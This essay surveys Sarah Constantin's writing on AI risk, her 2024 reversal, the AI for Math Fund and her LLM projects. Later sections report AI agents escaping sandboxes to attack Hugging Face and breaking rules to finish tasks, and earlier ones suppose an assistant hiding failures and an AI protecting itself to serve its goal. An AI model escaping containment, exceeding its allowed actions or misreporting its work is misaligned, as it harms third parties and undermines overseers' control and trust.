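Another reader doubted that people have an innate grasp of causation, given how hard it is to explain how it differs from correlation. The reader's example was a baseball player who once wore odd socks, played better, and kept wearing them. Others replied that people can use an idea without being able to describe it. Nobody needs a lesson to see that the wind moves the trees rather than the other way round, just as people can catch a ball without being able to solve the equations for its flight.

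**Goals that survive new concepts.** This part of the argument grew out of the "men" in the 2017 post, and one reader singled it out as especially strong. Suppose a program receives a picture of a room as 4,096 numbers, one for each pixel of a 64 × 64 image, counted row by row from the top left. Its goal is to keep a lamp in the middle of the room lit, which its designer has written as "keep number 2,081 high", referring to the pixel in row 33, column 33. Then someone installs a 128 × 128 camera. Number 2,081 is now in row 17, column 33, near the top left, where the picture shows only wall, so the program will work to keep a patch of wall bright unless someone steps in.

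An engineer who knows that both cameras show the same room can repair this by averaging each block of four new pixels into one old pixel. The repair is harder when the new description does not simply refine the old one. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping patients alive and has learned that "alive" means "with a beating heart". It then reads about open-heart surgery, in which surgeons stop the heart on purpose while a machine pumps the blood, and about ventilators, which can keep a heart beating after the brain has died. Being alive and having a heartbeat are now separate, and the old rule does not determine which the AI should protect. People usually cope because they cared about the patient all along and used the heartbeat as a sign of life. Constantin claimed that nobody knew how to build a machine that could do the same. An AI that was going to outwit humanity would have to revise its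 picture of the world many times, and without this ability it would lose its goal along the way.

An AI whose goal had drifted from lamps to walls might still do damage in pursuit of walls, so Constantin's point works best against the scenario where a machine follows one fixed aim for years.

Using chess as her own example, she wrote that an engine that had learned the game in one format would generally be unable to use its knowledge in another. A reader objected that you can easily connect a chess program to a vision network and let it play from pictures of the board. Someone replied that this makes two systems joined by code that a person wrote, and that the chess program itself still can't read a picture. A third reader thought it didn't matter that the system had separate parts, since a brain is also made of specialised pieces and no single neuron cares about the outside world.

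*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) bears on a related question. It describes a chess-playing transformer that followed the rules on boards very unlike those in its training, such as one with three white queens, and in variants like Horde, where White has only pawns. The model had therefore learned more than familiar positions. But the boards were still in the format it was trained on, so the result does not show that it could handle a different one.

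The essay also relied on the view that machine-learning engineers earned money and status from steady improvements to existing systems, so the missing ideas would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types", a phrase Constantin quotes from herself in *Rethinking AI*. These people would be few and tend to publish their ideas, so if the two sides of the debate stayed on speaking terms, it might be possible to persuade them one by one not to promote their theories too hard. A LessWrong reader found this hopeful but expected investment to grow so much over the next fifteen years that the world's best researchers would be working on these questions. Constantin came to share that criticism, and in May 2024 she withdrew much of the essay.

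### Latent agency and long timelines

Two objections on LessWrong were to Constantin's argument as a whole. The first was that an AI need not start with goals, because someone will eventually give it a prompt that requires goal-directed behaviour, and it will then behave like an agent. Another reader answered that a task can require agency without creating it. If Constantin was right that these systems were incapable of agency, they would do the task badly. The reader who had objected replied that the capability might already be there and need only the right prompt, and that ChatGPT showed signs of it when people asked it to make plans.

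In 2023 either side could have been right. Since then, developers have trained models to act as agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do this with goals supplied by a prompt, which supports the first reader's view, although an AI that keeps its own goals for years would be a further step.

The second objection concerned alignment rather than her claims about the technology. One reader was sad to see Constantin grant that alignment is hard and dispute only that AGI is near, and thought she should have done the reverse. The reader argued that anyone who shared her view of alignment should still be very worried, and might as well count as a doomer, because a decade or two is not long to solve a very hard problem. The essay's closing idea of persuading a few theorists is an answer to this, but it depends on there being only a few.

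The blog Deep Dish faced the same objection in 2025. Its author, a former doomer, credits Constantin's essay with starting an interest in agency, and quotes her description of a person who fiddles with a broken gadget on autopilot until a "moment of clarity" reveals how the parts fit together. However, the author gives up two of her premises, writing that LLMs had to work out causality and build world models to keep getting better at predicting text. The author instead argues against doom on the grounds that agents have something to lose. An amoeba acts to keep itself intact, while a language model has nothing comparable to hunger or blood pressure to defend, and so no reason to act of its own accord.

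Readers answered that survival is useful for almost any goal, so an AI that cared only about paperclips would still protect itself. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* accepts this but denies that LLMs will come to have such goals, a view it calls a strong hunch. One reader said the author sounded like a doomer with longer timelines. The author wondered whether that was true, having become less sure that having to test ideas in the physical world would hold back a fast-thinking AI.

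## A change of mind and work on AI since 2024

Constantin published *Rethinking AI* on 24 May 2024, thirteen months after "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", and said she no longer stood by the earlier essay as written. That essay had rested mostly on her doubt that machine learning was on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, or even what lets an animal's intelligence keep it alive. She now thought the industry would probably build real minds sooner or later, "fully intelligent in every sense that we are". She gave no new date to replace her 2023 estimate of ten years or more. She still did not feel worried, and she mostly sympathised with AI developers over activists who wanted regulation.

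### What she had got wrong about the industry

Most of the corrections concern people and money. In 2023 Constantin expected little investment in robots that learn, partly because chatbots were an easier way to make money and partly because few factories outside the electronics and car industries used even ordinary robots. Constantin felt "a little silly" after Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Skild reportedly raised close to $300 million for a general robotics model.

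The sums show that investors will fund the attempt, but not that a trained robot can compete on price with a conventional one, which she had also doubted.

She had also thought that departing from the prevailing approach would ruin a researcher's career. But Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), had since joined an AGI company. She had assumed that anyone insightful enough to get beyond enlarging models would see that superintelligence was a catastrophically bad idea and refuse to build it. By 2024 she had met people who seemed insightful to her and wanted to build it anyway.

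She traced these mistakes to a more general one. She had seen so much stagnation, in nuclear power and gene therapy for example, that she did not expect valuable things to happen just because they were possible. She had overlooked selection. If only one team in twenty is willing to try an unfashionable approach, and a large reward attracts fifty teams that decide independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, even though nearly all of them are as narrow-minded as she had thought. She made one exception, for work that someone prohibits by force.

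This makes it likely that somebody will test a promising approach to AGI, but not that the approach will work. Her bet on full minds therefore also requires that a workable approach exists and that someone will think of it. Her example of a difficult approach succeeding was Tesla's decision to build self-driving cars with cameras alone, without lidar, which measures distance with lasers. She believed that Tesla had the most advanced self-driving system on the market. But Tesla's system still needed a driver ready to take over, while Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars that used lidar.

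### What she still believed

Constantin still believed that mastery of the physical world has to come from interacting with it. She argued that papers, manuals and diagrams don't contain enough of the relevant information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try, so a language model trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She also offered to bet that however good DeepMind's protein-shape prediction program, AlphaFold, became, no drug would enter clinical trials without some kind of in vitro test (in a dish or test tube) before the animal tests.

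Constantin's bet looks safe in late 2026, though partly for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Tests on cells are cheap compared with animal studies, and regulators expect laboratory safety data before a trial in people, so a company would gain little by skipping cell tests even if its software were nearly always right. A harder test would be how many compounds a company has to make and try before finding a good one. If that number fell from thousands to five, Constantin would still win the bet, even though AI would have replaced most of the experiments.

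The broader claim has also held up fairly well. AI's most striking successes since 2024 have been in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer without a laboratory. But the claim is only that someone must run the experiments, and an AI that designed them and sent them to a laboratory would meet that requirement. The need for experiments therefore limits how fast AI can make discoveries more than whether it can make them.

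Her remaining doubt was about agency, which she admitted she did not fully understand. She thought that humans and other mammals clearly had it and that it might include awareness of one's own existence. She also thought that no current model had it, and that an AI would need it before it could reliably protect itself or gather resources.

A reader of *Rethinking AI* said that when half asleep, they can hold a conversation and answer simple questions, but can't do maths and remember nothing afterwards. To this reader, LLMs seemed like the part of the mind that still works in that state, built separately and to a superhuman standard. The reader was frightened that one breakthrough in agency might lead to superhuman AGI in less than five years. The comparison recalls Constantin's 2019 essay on people who aren't concentrating, and both have dated because models can now do difficult mathematics.

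Her claim about agency was reasonable for the models of May 2024 but a poor guide to the next two years. In 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a commenter on Schneier's *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites the incident as proof that agents can organise actions nobody has approved. Constantin meant more than this by agency, since an agent may break the rules to finish an assigned task without having any lasting interest in its own survival.

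### What she left open

Constantin had no settled opinion on what would happen once AGI existed. Until shortly before, she had sympathised with a commenter who called such speculation essentially theological, but the subject now seemed important to her. She thought the answer could be known in advance, if at all, only by reasoning from first principles, which she usually trusted less than reasoning from evidence. She warned that people might not have enough information to do more than guess.

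One question was how likely a nonhuman mind would be to have goals incompatible with human life. In a footnote, she extended "human life" to include any successors people would accept as worthy. She remarked that a modern Western reader can sympathise more easily with a Star Trek android than with Genghis Khan, so being biologically human may matter less than it seems.

Another was whether an AI with a rigid goal incompatible with human survival would be bad at acting in the real world because of that rigidity. LessWrong readers call such an AI a wrapper-mind, picturing a fixed goal wrapped around an otherwise flexible intelligence. The idea is close to her 2023 argument about the program that ends up guarding a patch of wall when its camera changes. An AI must be able to reinterpret its goal to avoid losing track of it, so it can't be completely rigid. This is only slightly reassuring, because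 an AI could be very flexible about what counts as a paperclip and still pursue only paperclips.

She also asked what people select for when they train AIs and buy AI products. The market and the rest of the human environment shape AIs much as natural selection shaped human brains, so perhaps they favour safe and friendly AIs by default. But buyers can select only for what they notice. If one assistant admits when it has failed a task and another covers up half its failures, a customer who can't detect the cover-up will think the second one is better and buy it.

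People can now check some of this by watching what agents do when a rule gets in their way. In a 2026 post on a legal question, for which Claude did most of the research, Constantin treated it as well known that swarms of experimental agents sometimes break out of their sandboxes (closed test environments) and carry out cyberattacks. Her first example was Hugging Face. She has not announced a firm view on AI doom to replace the one she gave up.

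### The AI for Math Fund

By the end of 2024 Constantin was helping to pay for AI research. On 5 December she announced a new $9.2 million fund to a mailing list of mathematicians and logicians (Constantin 2024, *AI for Math Fund announcement*). Its sponsors were Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs funds for science, and the trading firm XTX Markets, the founding donor. Its advisers included the mathematician Terence Tao. She particularly encouraged projects that used AI with proof assistants.

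A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof one logical step at a time. The user first has to write the theorem in a formal language. "The sum of two even numbers is even" becomes, roughly, "for all integers a and b, if there exist integers m and n with a = 2m and b = 2n, then there exists an integer k with a + b = 2k". The proof supplies k = m + n, and the program confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Proofs in research papers skip many steps, so translating one by hand can take a very long time. Auto-formalisation means having AI do the translation. Proof assistants are useful alongside language models because they can catch errors in the models' convincing but wrong proofs.

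Even if nobody reads the proof, a person still needs to read the formal statement, because the checker can't verify that it is the one the mathematician had in mind. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The obvious-looking rule "(a − b) + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, where (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3 instead of 2.

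In 2017 Constantin argued that nobody knew how to make machine learning reason with "all" and "there exists". The formal statement about even numbers uses those terms, and the fund was now supporting systems that had to handle them.

The AI for Math Fund offered grants of up to $1 million over as long as 24 months for work that was unlikely to happen otherwise, according to *Announcement AI for Math Fund*. Applicants could propose reliable software, open collections of theorems and proofs, textbooks and courses, or risky new ideas. Renaissance Philanthropy announced $18 million in awards on 17 September 2025. Tao explained that the fund had doubled its awards because so many applications were good. MIT News counted 29 winning projects, which makes the average grant about $620,000.

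Several of these projects link existing mathematics to proof assistants. David Roe and Andrew Sutherland at MIT planned to connect a large database of number theory to Lean's library of formal mathematics. Jasutan reports in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* that Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London is leading a two-year project to build a public dataset of formal statements from recent journal papers. A more speculative project at the University of Cambridge looks for new types of model with some of the structure of mathematical objects built in.

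Renaissance Philanthropy has since added $13.5 million to the AI for Math Fund, including $10.5 million for another round of grants, and put the total at $31.5 million. The announcement is dated 5 March 2025 but looks back on the 29 winners, so it is probably from 2026. ILLC's *AI for Math Fund Summer Fellowship* advertised seven places for students to spend ten weeks of summer 2026 with the fund's research teams.

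AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Willison (2026), on 20 November, quotes the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who recalls that on one result Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge and Claude also formalised the arguments. Claude is a company's general-purpose model, so the big laboratories would probably have made much of this progress without the fund. But formal checking has become more useful, because AI can produce proofs faster than people can read them.

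Some LessWrong readers had doubted that anyone should speed up AI for mathematics. One asked whether it would improve automated AI research and hasten an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. A defender conceded that it might, but thought better programming ability would matter more. The defender also argued that mathematical AI was essential for "guaranteed safe AI", the attempt to prove that a system will stay within set limits. The critic found that plan too speculative to count, and feared that the money would draw mathematicians, especially unreflective ones, into improving AI's abilities. The defender answered that engineers already use related methods to check systems, and that the other plans for controlling superintelligence were even more speculative.

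Events have weakened the fear about speed, since $9.2 million was very little compared with what the companies spend, but they have done little to support the hope about safety. Mathematicians can prove a theorem about even numbers because everyone agrees what "even" means. To prove that an AI will not harm anyone, someone must first define harm in a formal language and describe enough of the world in that language for the definition to apply.

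In March 2025, the editors' introduction to Constantin's *LLM Applications I Want To See* on Pirate Wires described her as a program officer at Renaissance Philanthropy. It is unclear whether she still works there. Renaissance Philanthropy's 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Associate, AI for Math*, mentions a principal scientist but no names. In a post from the same year, Constantin described evaluating grants for two other programmes, ACX Grants, which the blogger Scott Alexander runs, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, the former chairman of MetaMed. She has also held a fellowship at the Roots of Progress Institute.

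### Putting language models to use

Three weeks after *Rethinking AI*, Constantin published a post on fine-tuning LLMs for style transfer, subtitled "Why haven't you made your own fine-tune yet?" Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a small set of examples. For style transfer, the examples train the model to change how a text sounds while keeping its content.

She developed this do-it-yourself attitude in *LLM Applications I Want To See*. Constantin complained that developers were competing to build a slightly better ChatGPT and neglecting specific uses. Of the uses they did pursue, she disliked chatbot toys for small children and bots that write emails, and she had cancelled an AI diary because it preached at her. She proposed six alternatives:

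- a browser filter that learns from highlighted examples which text a user doesn't want to see
- colour-coding of text by features such as politics, humour or anger
- a digest of the facts in sources too unpleasant to read
- a translator from official language into plain language
- an app that judges personal disputes
- a moderator for group chats that notices when people dodge questions or gang up on someone

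Someone who mutes the word "woke" for political reasons also loses "I woke up this morning". The filter would solve that problem, but it would make mistakes of its own. If 50 of 1,000 posts are unwanted, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly hides 5% of the others, it will hide 45 unwanted posts and about 48 good ones. Users would not notice the loss unless they checked what was behind the blanks.

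The app for disputes is the most original proposal. Each person describes the quarrel without seeing the other accounts, and everyone receives the same verdict. Constantin argued that the model only has to be impartial, like a roll of the dice, and not necessarily right, so that both sides can agree in advance to accept the result. But a skilled writer may sway a language model, which would make it less impartial than dice. Users could test for this by having someone rewrite both accounts in the same flat style and checking whether the verdict changes.

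One reader wrote simple versions of two of the ideas, a highlighter for emotions and a plain-English translator. That supports Constantin's view that many of these tools could be built without better models. She admitted that some did not need LLMs at all, since the dating site OkCupid was matching people by their questionnaire answers in 2010.

In *Tech for Thinking* (June 2025), Constantin worried about cheating in schools, falling literacy and attention spans, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users, which can distort their picture of the world. These are risks from LLMs as a medium, like those from television or social media. She thought people could still shape the medium because they had only begun to build it. She wanted information technology to resemble a library with idealistic librarians, who serve everyone without preaching or censoring, and suggested a workshop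 to turn such hopes into products.

In 2026 she built something close to the fact digest herself. *Science and News Twitter/X Summarizer* describes an app she made with Claude Fable for people who want the site's information without its hostility. The app finds news by searching for words such as "war" and "election" in several languages, and groups the results by story. For science, it follows links to journal articles and sorts them by field. It ranks both news and science by engagement, so it still depends on the site's users to decide what is important.

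### Statistics on 803 biotech companies

In *Biotech Startup Stats*, Constantin used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study what predicts whether a biotech company will succeed. She collected US stock-market filings and share prices for 803 drug companies founded after 2000 that had filed to go public. Claude read each company's description of its business and recorded the type of drug, the diseases, the biological targets and how far trials had got.

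By her count, 31% of the companies had failed and 22% had been acquired. Another 40% were still trading but below their first share price, and only 7% were trading above it. The failed companies tended to be older than those trading below their first share price, which suggests that many of the latter hadn't failed yet.

Constantin then fitted a multinomial logistic regression. For each outcome, this model adds up weighted features of the company to get a score s, and the outcome's probability is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all four outcomes. For example, a feature that adds 0.7 to the score for failure roughly doubles the odds of failure relative to each of the other outcomes, because e⁰·⁷ is about 2.

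Companies outside California, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania were much more likely to fail. Companies working on rare diseases were more likely to find a buyer or to gain in value. Companies that went public during Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, found buyers more often than those that went public earlier or later. The best target was PD-1, a protein that cancer drugs block so that the immune system can attack tumours. Cancer companies as a whole did no better than average, nor did those with cell therapies, which mildly surprised her.

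She phrased several of these results as advice, such as "Do IPO at Phase III". One commenter objected that companies don't choose rare diseases at random. Many rare diseases have a single known genetic cause, so the companies may succeed because they understand the biology, which the regression didn't measure. Large drug firms also buy such companies for the prices they can charge, which doesn't necessarily mean the companies' science is better. Another commenter suspected survivorship bias in the Phase III result. A company with a drug in Phase III has already passed the earlier trials, where many drugs fail, and delaying its IPO would not improve a weak drug.

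Constantin partly anticipated this when she wrote about the "selection effect" of being in a biotech hub. Her earlier warning about subgroups, from the longevity institute, also applies because this study compared many diseases, drug types and targets. The results are most useful as a description of which companies did well.

She introduced the study by saying that Claude Code had made data analysis "too cheap to meter", whereas in 2024 she had found chatbots slower than her own script at reformatting a file. But the study used records that American law requires public companies to file in one place, so nobody had to negotiate with a factory manager to get them. For private data, the obstacle she had described at Palantir remained.

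Constantin still writes on many subjects besides AI. In an October 2026 post, she reports the most common colours in the new spring and summer fashion collections, which she counts with a script that calls GPT-4o.
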